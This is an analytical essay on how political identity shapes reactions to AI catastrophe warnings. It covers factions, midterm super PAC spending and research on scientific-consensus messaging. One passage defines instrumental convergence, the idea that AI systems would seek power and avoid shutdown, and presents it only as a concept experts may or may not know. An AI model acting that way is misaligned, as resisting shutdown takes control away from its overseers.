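Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, describe three camps in the debate over AI: people who warn of existential risk, accelerationists who want to unleash the technology, and critical scholars who emphasise present harms. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts six. Both classifications are the writers' own, and neither comes with evidence about how camps treat members who change their minds. Any claim about what accepting a catastrophe warning would signal to other members is therefore an inference from what those members write.

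Technology investors and accelerationists present developing AI quickly as a duty. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls AI possibly the best thing civilisation has created and "far from a risk that we should fear". Sacks wants to help American companies win by "getting a lot of red tape out of the way". According to Gage, this camp believes that regulation protects established companies and helps China. A member who accepted a catastrophe warning would be conceding the best argument for regulation, and colleagues might think she had become timid. Accepting the warning might also lose her money, so self-interest could explain disbelief within the camp just as well as group loyalty does.

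Warnings of AI catastrophe fit populist conservatives' existing belief that an arrogant elite endangers everyone else. Hawley says AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". But many warnings come from that same elite, and since September accepting one has also meant contradicting the president. Some of a populist's friends may therefore think he is brave to believe a warning, while others think he is gullible.

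Religious and family conservatives talk more about human dignity and children. Pope Leo XIV, whose words appeal well beyond American conservatives, has asked AI's builders to "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work". The Institute for Family Studies, an American research group, objects to chatbots that pose as children's friends. In this camp, fear of AI could show that a person takes human life seriously. But talk of a superhuman mind may sound uncomfortably like worship. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, two prominent critics of AI hype, complain that extinction scenarios make AI seem "godlike", according to a Religion News Service article.

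The left's critics of technology companies care most about who owns AI. Koebler (2026), in *‘There Is One Fight’*, called the midterm elections a "wholesale rejection of Silicon Valley's worldview". Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, described data centres, AI and "tech oligarchs" as the losers. People who think this way can see believing a chief executive's warning as falling for a sales pitch, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. A warning that blamed the executives' greed would probably carry less stigma.

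Researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, have a similar suspicion and also a professional grievance. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial, quotes the editors' view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". If one of these researchers took up extinction, they might seem to care more about hypothetical victims than about people an algorithm has already harmed.

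In the AI safety community, believing the warnings is normal, so a member who doubts them might lose friends or a job. Many members have links to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, or to the rationality community, which formed through online discussion of how to reason better. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that these two communities shape the whole discussion of AI risk and that journalists should make this clear. If the theory of identity-protective cognition is right, group loyalty could raise members' estimates of the danger as easily as it lowers investors' estimates.

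Members of the safety community also disagree about what to do. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who wants Anthropic or OpenAI to stop even if nobody else does. It also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, another critic of the companies, who complained that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace but wouldn't be the first to slow down.

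### "Doomers" and "woke AI"

Opponents may use the word "doomer" both for someone who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and for someone who sees a 90 percent chance, though their views are very different. The word describes a gloomy kind of person, so anyone who accepts a warning seems to be admitting to a character flaw. The label can therefore turn a forecast into a matter of identity. Few people want to be a doomer if their friends use the word as an insult, even if they could argue about the probability without embarrassment.

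*Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, from the conservative news site The Daily Wire, uses the word "hysteria" in a similar way. It attacks the Anthropic employee who resigned over safety in September, pointing out that he was new to the company and not senior, and suggesting that he had planned to quit from the start. His short time there is a fair reason to doubt that he had inside knowledge, but it has no bearing on whether the company's more senior researchers are right.

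"Woke AI" refers to a different complaint, that chatbots have a left-wing bias, but this complaint may still affect how conservatives receive catastrophe warnings. Someone who has mostly heard about "safe" AI in stories about chatbots censoring conservatives could easily take a call for AI safety as a call for more censorship.

Conservative outlets have published such stories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage of AI risks across outlets with different political leanings. Right-leaning outlets reported risks such as the government misusing AI to "push a leftist agenda", and AI models favouring news sources like *The Washington Post*.

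*Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) analysed how Fox News has covered AI risk since the release of ChatGPT. The channel presented it mainly as a Chinese threat to the nation, as overreach by "the Left", and as something individuals must deal with themselves. Each framing suggests a remedy other than restraining AI companies. For example, if the danger is that China will win the AI race, slowing American development makes it worse.

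Hansen calls this pattern a "red-techno scare", a modern form of anti-communism. She found the themes in Fox's broadcasts, but the name is her interpretation, and she says she favours a different way of talking about AI. Neither study measured how the coverage affected its audience. The Zika experiment gives some reason to expect an effect, because tying the virus to climate change or immigration changed which readers worried about it. Fox's coverage is also mixed, and the Daily Wire complains that Fox interviewed the departing Anthropic employee too.

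### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

The charge that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms does much to divide researchers who study those harms from the safety community. If stories about extinction make people care less about biased algorithms, a researcher on bias who repeats them hurts her own cause, and her colleagues have good reason to object.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge in three preregistered experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*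 so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

As intended, the extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows the headlines' effects on how people rated immediate harms. If the charge that extinction warnings reduce concern about immediate harms were right, these effects should be negative.

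| Rating of immediate harms | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be large (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six numbers is negative, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The unweighted average of the two results for impact is a very small fall, about 0.16 on a ten-point scale. After correcting for the number of tests, the only clearly significant result in the table is the rise of 0.18. In that study, reading about extinction made people slightly more likely to believe in immediate harms as well. People also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

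This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed supply of worry, but it doesn't settle whether institutions do. A newspaper has one front page and a legislature has limited time, so a hearing on extinction may well replace one on facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes this distinction and notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Participants also read the headlines once and answered immediately, while the public has heard such warnings for years.

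Critics also say that extinction warnings increase hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm, since it excited investors and made people worry about where the technology was heading. Even if the warnings attracted money, a critic would have to show that the money made present harms harder to address.

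Critics also charge that the warnings help the largest companies. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that strict licensing and costly compliance rules could, depending on their design, keep out smaller developers and open-source competitors. Andreessen's camp makes much the same argument from the opposite political direction. An accelerationist and a left-wing scholar may therefore reject a warning for the same reason, which need not involve loyalty to either group.

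### The camps' arguments without their names

The Institute for Family Studies tested how far these arguments appeal to voters. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports the institute's survey of almost 6,200 Americans, which combined a national sample with larger samples from six states, five of them Republican. Participants read statements by well-known people without learning who had made them.

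Sixty percent of respondents agreed with Pope Leo's call for moral discernment, and 44 percent with Hawley's attack on AI. Thirty-eight percent agreed with Sam Altman's praise of AI for science, and 35 percent with Sacks's call for less red tape. Andreessen's statement had the least support, with 32 percent agreeing and 31 percent disagreeing. Unqualified enthusiasm for AI evidently has little appeal, which fits the survey's finding that only 8 percent of voters found AI's future "exciting" while 36 percent called it "a big threat".

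The comparison isn't entirely fair to the less popular statements. It is hard to object to moral discernment, whereas Andreessen's statement makes several bold claims. None of the five statements warns of catastrophe, so the survey can't show how many people side with the safety community. The researchers also hid the speakers' names, which removed the cue that would trigger identity protection. For example, a Democrat who agreed with Hawley's statement might change her mind if she learned it was his.

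The survey also included an experiment in which each participant considered a candidate whose party, Democratic or Republican, and position on AI were assigned at random. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican voters turned against Republican candidates who wanted to stop states from regulating AI. In the most Democratic states, Republican voters favoured such candidates. This is a division within one party, but it is over who should make the rules. The institute has campaigned against overriding state laws, although it tried to word its questions neutrally. People's answers about what would change their vote are also a poor guide to how they actually vote.

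### Four kinds of worrier

In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) analyzed the answers 5,255 Americans gave to nine Pew questions in August 2024. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by similar patterns of answers rather than by categories chosen in advance.

| Group | Share of adults | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" about most risks; want more regulation |
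| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" about every risk; distrust AI |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned"; divided or unsure about regulation |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed answers; most excited about AI and most trusting of it |

Party had little to do with which group a person was in. Republicans had about 20 percent higher odds than Democrats of belonging to Extreme Alarm rather than Concerned Pragmatists, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Ten characteristics together, including party, ideology, age, sex, race and education, did little to help predict a person's group. The same four patterns appeared when the researchers analysed Democrats and Republicans separately, though the match was weaker for at least one of them.

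Three of the four groups, however, differ mainly in whether people ticked "somewhat", "very" or "extremely", so they aren't separate camps. That difference could reflect how strongly a person tends to answer any survey. People in the Extreme Alarm group also rated speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as worse problems than others did. Rafe and colleagues see this as a sign of underlying worldviews, as Douglas and Wildavsky would have predicted, but some people may worry more about everything.

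The nine questions covered subjects such as bias, privacy, impersonation and lost jobs, but not extinction or loss of control, and respondents answered them before Trump returned to office. The study is therefore evidence that general unease about AI had not become partisan by 2024, but it provides little evidence about catastrophe warnings in 2026.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

In 2026 the camps spent heavily on elections for the first time, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage puts the total for AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by November 6, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a different tracker and gives $79 million across 68 seats. *How crypto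 and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) gives $250 million, but that includes the cryptocurrency industry's spending.

| Network | Main donors | Aim | General election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Light regulation and one national law that overrides the states | Lost its competitive races; won mostly safe seats |
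| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its non-profit arm) | Binding safety rules, with support from both parties | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making the AI industry's money a liability | Every candidate they targeted lost |

Donations show how deeply technologists are split. OpenAI's president funded one side and Anthropic the other, and Gage lists OpenAI employees among the donors to a New York group allied with Public First. It is therefore hard to argue that catastrophe warnings simply serve the leading companies, since OpenAI's president helped fund the opposition.

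The results are much weaker evidence about what voters think, because the candidates Leading the Future backed who lost competitive races were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The group's largest general-election spending was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Gage counts two more competitive defeats, in Montana and North Carolina, while *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) counts South Carolina as the network's only competitive race.

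The same problem affects the perfect record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. Gage gives it as 11 for 11, but both groups targeted the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so only ten candidates lost, and nine of them were Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so his party's good year can hardly explain his defeat, but one race is very little evidence.

The most expensive fight over AI took place inside the Democratic Party. In a New York primary in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, and industry money may have contributed to his defeat. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law and supported a moratorium on data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

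Few of the advertisements warned of an AI catastrophe. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, reports that Leading the Future and Public First largely avoided AI in their advertisements. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) describes a collection of more than 175 advertisements from AI super PACs, most of which also did not mention AI. Hashim and colleagues mention one exception, a Montana advertisement in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of human extinction. In Michigan, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed, who wants to ban superintelligence, defeated a Republican for a Senate seat, though he tied AI mainly to jobs and the cost of living.

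The election may matter more for its effect on who delivers the warnings. Public First wanted both parties to take up the issue, but nearly all the winners it backed were Democrats. The main exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, and a cryptocurrency network had spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent. Warnings in the new Congress are therefore more likely to come mainly from Democrats, as warnings about climate change did.

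### Why opposing a data centre isn't fear of extinction

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, went against the industry. These votes were the clearest alliance between camps in 2026, with left-wing critics and Trump's populist supporters voting together against the investors. But the measures were not a national sample, because places where residents have already organised against a data centre are the most likely to vote on one.

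These voters' opposition is also weak evidence that they believe in AI catastrophe, because people have plenty of other reasons to vote against a data centre. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of a town's voters think AI could cause a catastrophe, and that 75 percent of them vote to block a data centre, compared with 70 percent of the other voters. The measure passes with 72 percent of the vote, and about 42 percent of its supporters believe in the danger, hardly more than in the town as a whole.

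Those reasons were prominent in the campaign. Democratic advertisements attacked tax breaks for data-centre developers, and Hashim and colleagues conclude that AI mattered mainly by adding to worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. In Perry, Ohio, the measure put conditions on companies seeking tax breaks. Annenberg's surveys also suggest that opposition to local data centres is separate from the belief that AI will harm the country, since opposition rose sharply between spring and summer while the share expecting harm fell slightly.

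Polls about the election can mislead in the same way. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in an October New York Times/Siena poll that let people name their most important issue, fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centres. People readily call an issue important when a pollster mentions it, and a question that combines AI and data centres can't distinguish fear of the technology from anger about power bills.

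Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype has an extra reason to vote against a data centre, since it would waste land and electricity on a product that doesn't work. Someone who fears catastrophe may still want it built, if she thinks a careful American company should stay ahead of China. If a company offered to pay for its own power and water, some opponents would drop their objection, but the offer wouldn't reassure someone who fears extinction.

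## What happens when people are told that experts agree

Most people can't check for themselves whether AI might escape human control, so campaigners may want to tell them what experts think. Climate campaigners have long told people that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. In experiments, this message is good at correcting people's beliefs about what scientists think, but it changes their own beliefs about the climate only a little and their support for action hardly at all. There is little sign that it backfires among conservatives. AI experts agree much less than climate scientists do, so an honest message about their views would probably have less effect.

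### The gateway belief model

The theory behind these messages is the gateway belief model, which van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested on 1,104 Americans. It describes a chain of effects:

1. The message raises a person's estimate of how many scientists agree.
2. The higher estimate strengthens her own belief that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and makes her worry more.
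3. Belief and worry raise her support for action.

Participants answered the same questions before and after the message, on scales from 0 to 100. The message raised their estimate of scientific agreement by 12.8 points. The researchers then estimated how much each later answer moved for every point of movement in the answers before it. Multiplying along the chain gives the effect that the model implies at each stage:

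- **Belief that climate change is happening:** 12.8 × 0.12 = 1.54 points.
- **Belief that humans cause it:** 12.8 × 0.15 = 1.92 points.
- **Worry:** (12.8 × 0.07) + (1.54 × 0.07) + (1.92 × 0.13) = 1.25 points.
- **Support for action:** (1.54 × 0.08) + (1.92 × 0.08) + (1.25 × 0.19) = 0.51 points.

Support for action rises by only about half a point out of 100, because each link passes on a small fraction of the change before it. Even if every link after the message were twice as strong, support would rise by only about 2.3 points. The model therefore predicts a weak effect on policy. People learn from the message what scientists have concluded about the cause of warming, but have to work out for themselves what anyone should do about it.

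### How far the message moves people

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The gateway belief model*, repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans. They disguised its purpose with questions about drunk driving and the Apple Watch. They told participants they would see a random statement from a large database, but everyone in the message group saw the 97 percent figure. The control group sorted words. The message raised people's estimate of scientific agreement by about 16 points more than the word task did. It raised support for action by 0.08 points on a seven-point scale.

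Researchers usually compare such results in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The effect was 0.88 standard deviations on perceived agreement but only 0.09 on support for action. If the scores follow a bell curve and one person is picked at random from each group, the person who saw the message would show the bigger rise in perceived agreement about 73 percent of the time. For support for action, the figure would be about 52.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for a message that had no effect.

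In their 2022 meta-analysis, *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments, of which 33 were about climate change, eight about genetically modified food and two about vaccines. The average effects were smaller than those of the 2019 experiment. Effects were smaller still in the few preregistered experiments (0.36 on perceived agreement and 0.08 on belief), though their difference from the average could be due to chance.

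Most of these experiments took place in the United States. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) describes a preregistered experiment with 10,527 people in countries including China, Egypt and Brazil. The participants came mainly from social media, and about two-thirds had a university degree, so they don't represent their countries well. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

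| | Perceived agreement | Own belief | Worry | Support for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Linden and colleagues, 2019 | 0.88 | 0.14 to 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022 | 0.55 | 0.12 | not covered | not covered |
| 27-country test, 2024 | 0.47 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Results on whether the message raises support for action seem to conflict. The 27-country test found weak evidence that it has no effect, but *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025), which pooled nine studies with 12,975 participants, found that it raises support. A true effect of about 0.05 would fit both the 2019 experiment and the 27-country test, since it lies within the margin of error of each. That effect would be very small, and the 2019 experiment asked only a vague question, whether people should be doing more or less about climate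 change. It is much easier to agree that people should do more than to support a tax on petrol.

### Do conservatives resist it?

In the 2019 experiment, conservatives raised their estimate of scientific agreement more than liberals did, although identity-protective cognition would lead them to resist a message that supports what they see as the other side's cause. They also had more room to raise it, because they started at 62 percent and liberals at 76. The message's effects on people's own beliefs, worry and support for action did not reliably differ by ideology.

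Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, combined 20 American experiments with 19,200 participants in total. The average effect of consensus messages on climate attitudes was 0.11 standard deviations among liberals, 0.08 among moderates and 0.06 among conservatives. The difference between liberals and conservatives could easily be chance, and the effect on conservatives just missed statistical significance. "Reactance" is the anger and arguing back that people sometimes feel when someone tries to persuade them. Some conservatives probably react this way, but not strongly enough to make the messages backfire on average.

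Taken at face value, these figures mean that the message makes both groups slightly more concerned and widens the gap between them by 0.05 standard deviations. This is a small gain for a campaigner who wants more people to accept climate science, but not for one who wants less polarization.

In the 27-country test, right-leaning people moved further overall because they started lower. But if two people both began by thinking that 75 percent of scientists agreed, the left-leaning one was likely to move further than the right-leaning one. So politics did affect how much weight people gave the message, even though the right had looked more receptive. Distrust of climate scientists could explain this just as well as identity protection.

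Individual studies have reported backfire effects. In *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017), Kahan cites one among Americans who strongly favour free markets and another among politically sophisticated Republicans. In their reply, *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach pointed out that the researchers who reported the free-market result later failed to reproduce it in a larger American sample.

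### Who counts as an expert

The strongest evidence against consensus messages comes from an experiment on how people recognise experts. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010) described invented scientists with excellent credentials and randomly varied the position each one took. Participants then said whether each scientist was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

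The Journalist's Resource reports that when the scientist called global warming a high risk, 88 percent of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert. When he called it a low risk, 86 percent of hierarchical individualists did. When a scientist said that concealed handguns were dangerous, 80 percent of egalitarian communitarians thought he was an expert, compared with 23 percent of hierarchical individualists.

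This could give people a false picture of what most scientists think, even if they hear from a fair sample. Suppose a man hears from 100 scientists, of whom 90 warn of a danger and 10 say there is none. He counts as experts all 10 who reassure him but only 30 of those who warn him, so he thinks 75 percent of experts see a danger, rather than 90 percent. His neighbour rejects most of the reassuring scientists and thinks nearly every expert sees a danger, and both believe they are following the science.

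A consensus message partly avoids this problem by giving people a count that someone else has made. That may be why conservatives in the later experiments readily raised their estimates. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that changing one's mind about what scientists believe is less threatening than changing it about the climate itself. A conservative can accept that 97 percent of climate scientists hold a view and still think the view is wrong.

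However, he may then think less of the scientists. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues report that consensus messages shape people's views of climate scientists as well as of climate change. As the earlier calculations about trust showed, a reasonable person can think less of a source for making an unwelcome claim without wishing to please a group. This could also explain the results of the 2010 experiment.

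### The dispute over the 2015 experiment

Kahan also reanalysed the data from the original test of the gateway belief model. Only 115 of the 1,104 participants were in the control group, which read about subjects such as a new *Star Wars* series. Everyone else saw one of ten versions of the 97 percent message. The 2015 paper reported increases in belief, worry and support for action for the two groups combined, so readers couldn't tell whether the message had caused them.

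When Kahan separated the groups, the people who had seen the message were only 2.5 points higher on support for action and 1.3 points higher on belief that climate change is happening. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The clear effect was on perceived agreement, but even this may partly reflect memory, since nearly a third of the people who had just read that 97 percent of climate scientists agreed gave exactly 97 percent as their own estimate.

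His other criticism is that, although the researchers assigned the message at random, the later links in the chain are correlations between changes in people's answers. A participant who is in a more agreeable mood by the end of the survey might mark everything a little higher. Her estimate of scientific agreement and her worry would rise together, though neither caused the other. If many people did this, the half-point rise in support for action would be an artefact.

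In their reply, van der Linden and colleagues compared how much each person's answers had changed, which is a more sensitive test than comparing final answers. By this measure, the message significantly increased worry and the belief that humans cause climate change. The average increases in support for action and in the belief that climate change is happening were still not significant on the usual two-sided test. However, 40 percent of the people who saw the message had an above-median change in support for action, compared with 21 percent of the control group, a significant difference. The researchers attributed the weaker results on averages to the small control group and noted that the message significantly affected every outcome in their experiment with 6,301 people.

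Whether the 2015 data show an effect on support for action therefore depends on the statistical test, so they are weak evidence either way. The larger experiment addresses Kahan's criticism fairly well on whether the message changes belief and worry, because it directly compared two groups of the same size. It can't fully address his criticism of the causal chain, because researchers can't randomly assign worry.

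### Why the campaigns did not close the climate gap

A simpler objection to consensus messages is that climate advocates had used them for more than a decade by 2017 and Americans were still divided. Van der Linden and colleagues call this "the stasis argument" and reply that most people never took in the message. In 2014, 12 percent of Americans knew that at least 90 percent of climate scientists agreed. In a later reply, they put the figure at 13 percent for 2017, and Rode and colleagues cite about 20 percent for 2020. Opponents of climate policy were also spreading the claim that scientists disagreed. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, found that misinformation lowers people's estimates of scientific agreement, which in turn lowers their support for action.

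This reply is reasonable, since a message that few people have absorbed can't have changed many minds. But it also implies that success in an experiment, where everyone has to read the message, is weak evidence of what a campaign will achieve. One study that Kahan cites found that the effect on Americans' beliefs about the cause of climate change had disappeared six months later.

Consensus messages move liberals and conservatives by similar amounts, so even a campaign that reached everybody would leave the gap between them about where it was. The persistence of the gap is therefore weaker evidence against these messages than it seems. The stasis argument is a fair criticism of anyone who promised that consensus messages would end polarization, but less fair to someone who hoped only to raise concern.

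Consensus messages can change behaviour outside the laboratory. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* describes a large field study in the Czech Republic in which telling people that doctors widely trusted the COVID-19 vaccines led more people to get vaccinated. But a vaccine protects the person who takes it, so people had a personal reason to get the answer right, which they mostly lack with climate change and AI.

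### What a truthful message about AI could say

Climate scientists can claim 97 percent agreement because the question is narrow and is about something already happening. AI catastrophe warnings are about the future, and experts may agree that a risk exists but disagree about how likely it is or what to do about it.

Experts agree most on whether the risk deserves attention. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The 2023 statement on extinction risk also reflects this agreement. It gave no probability and proposed no policy, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could both sign it. That helped attract famous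 signatories, but it also means the public can't learn from their signatures how worried to be.

Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent. Yet 68 percent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. A campaigner and an AI company could each pick a true figure from this survey and leave the public with opposite impressions. The survey is three years old, so its figures may not describe what researchers think now.

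There is less evidence about remedies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*, reports that 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the means to pace AI development. She describes this as part of broad support within the industry for slowing down. But asking for the means to slow AI is different from asking to slow it, and the signatures don't show what other employees think. If the laboratories employed 20,000 people, a made-up figure, about 6 percent would have signed. The rest might disagree, fear for their jobs or never have seen the letter.

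| Subject of agreement | A truthful message | An overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the risk deserves attention | In a small 2025 survey, 78 percent of AI experts said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Experts agree that AI will cause a catastrophe |
| How likely a catastrophe is | In 2023, AI researchers disagreed widely, and more than a third saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction | Experts put the chance of extinction at 10 percent |
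| What to do | More than 1,100 laboratory employees asked the government to build the means to pace AI | AI workers want a pause |

None of these truthful messages comes close to the 97 percent figure. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues counted only 82 percent or more as a high consensus, so even the 78 percent in Field's survey is lower than what most of the experiments tested. One version of the message in the 27-country test added that 88 percent of the climate experts in one survey considered climate change a crisis, but this did not increase worry or support for action. One reason may be that participants already guessed the figure was about 84 percent. The researchers also suggest that 88 percent may be too low to persuade people, because even a little visible dissent can weaken a consensus message.

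A truthful message about AI could reduce concern. The gateway belief model relies on people underestimating how far experts agree. Someone who assumes that most AI researchers expect a disaster would find a median estimate of 5 percent reassuring. Many people may assume this, since most Americans already say they are concerned about human survival. Campaigners should find out what the public believes about AI experts before trying to correct it.

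It's also debatable whether AI researchers are the right experts. They know how the systems work, but a forecast of catastrophe also depends on how companies, governments and criminals behave. In Field's survey, only 21 percent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to seek power and avoid shutdown. A critic could argue from this that most researchers haven't studied the danger, and a believer could reply that they would worry more if they had. Quoting only AI safety specialists has the opposite weakness, because people who thought the danger was small would be less likely to enter that field.

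Newswise's *Understanding Scientific Consensus May Correct Misperceptions About GMOs but Not Climate Change* describes research in which people learned what scientific consensus means and then what most scientists think. This corrected beliefs about genetically modified food but worked less well for climate change. One possible reason is that Americans haven't divided by party over modified food. If so, an honest message about what AI experts think would work better now than after Americans have divided by party over the danger.

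All of this is extrapolated from research on climate, food and vaccines. A direct test would show each of the truthful messages in the table to a different group, show another group no message, and ask everyone how much they think experts agree, how likely they think catastrophe is, and what they think of particular policies. It should also include a message that reports the disagreement in full. That message may persuade fewer people at first, but its readers would have less reason to feel misled if they later heard a sceptical AI researcher on television.

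### Telling people that the other party agrees

Another kind of consensus cue is a message that ordinary Democrats and Republicans agree. It provides little evidence about whether AI is dangerous, since most voters know no more about AI than the person hearing the message. But she does learn from it that people in her own party hold the belief. That should help if identity protection is the main obstacle, though not if she doubts that anyone can predict what AI will do.

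Messages about public agreement may also affect policy support more directly. The 27-country study cites an earlier finding that telling people how many others consider climate action urgent raised support for action more than telling them how many believe in climate change. In the gateway belief model, a message about action targets a belief closer to policy support, so less of its effect is lost in the intermediate steps.

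In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people meet someone whose opinion doesn't fit that person's party. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue, wrote down their position and discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot presented itself as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and whether it agreed or disagreed with the participant. This is hard to do with human partners because members of the other party usually disagree on the issue too.

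The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. The researchers measured how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards the other, and how much further away they thought the other party was on the issue.

| Chatbot | Gap in warmth between the parties | Perceived gap on the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agreed | Fell by 11 percent | Fell by 19 percent |
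| Own party, disagreed | Fell by 7 percent | Fell by 9 percent |

Talking with an opponent who agreed with them made people warmer towards the other party. When people talked with a fellow party member who disagreed, the gap in their warmth towards the two parties shrank mainly because they became cooler towards their own, which is a less attractive way to reduce polarization. Participants also found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying, so they might not choose to have them.

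The conversations did not change people's own positions on the issue, and nearly all their other effects had disappeared at least four weeks later. A cross-party message about AI therefore probably wouldn't persuade a sceptic that the danger is real. It might still slow the process by which an opinion on AI becomes a sign of party membership, because that depends on what people think each party believes. Campaigners would have to keep repeating the message, though, and a statistic in a leaflet may well have less effect than a conversation. The experiment also tested conversations with one apparent party member at a time, not a claim about millions of voters.

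Campaigns can report plenty of agreement on AI, such as the strong support in both parties for keeping it under human control. Majorities of both parties also thought in September 2026 that AI was developing too fast, but the Republican majority was slim. A few more speeches by party leaders could end that majority, and a campaign that kept citing it would then give sceptics a good reason to distrust its other claims.

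## Which messengers moved sceptical groups, and which lost their trust

Most warnings reach the public from a particular person or organisation, rather than as a report of what large numbers of people think. In American experiments on vaccines and climate change, doubters usually responded better to someone from their own side than to an outsider. The gains were mostly modest, and few researchers checked whether they lasted. Endorsements from the other party's leaders often had no effect or put people off. Hardly any experiments have varied who delivers an AI catastrophe warning, so the case for any particular messenger on AI rests mostly on research into other issues.

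### Belonging to the group and speaking against interest

A messenger who belongs to the audience's group shows by example that a person can accept a warning and remain a member. A messenger who speaks against his own interest, or against the side people expect him to take, gives the audience better evidence, because he probably wouldn't give the warning unless he believed it.

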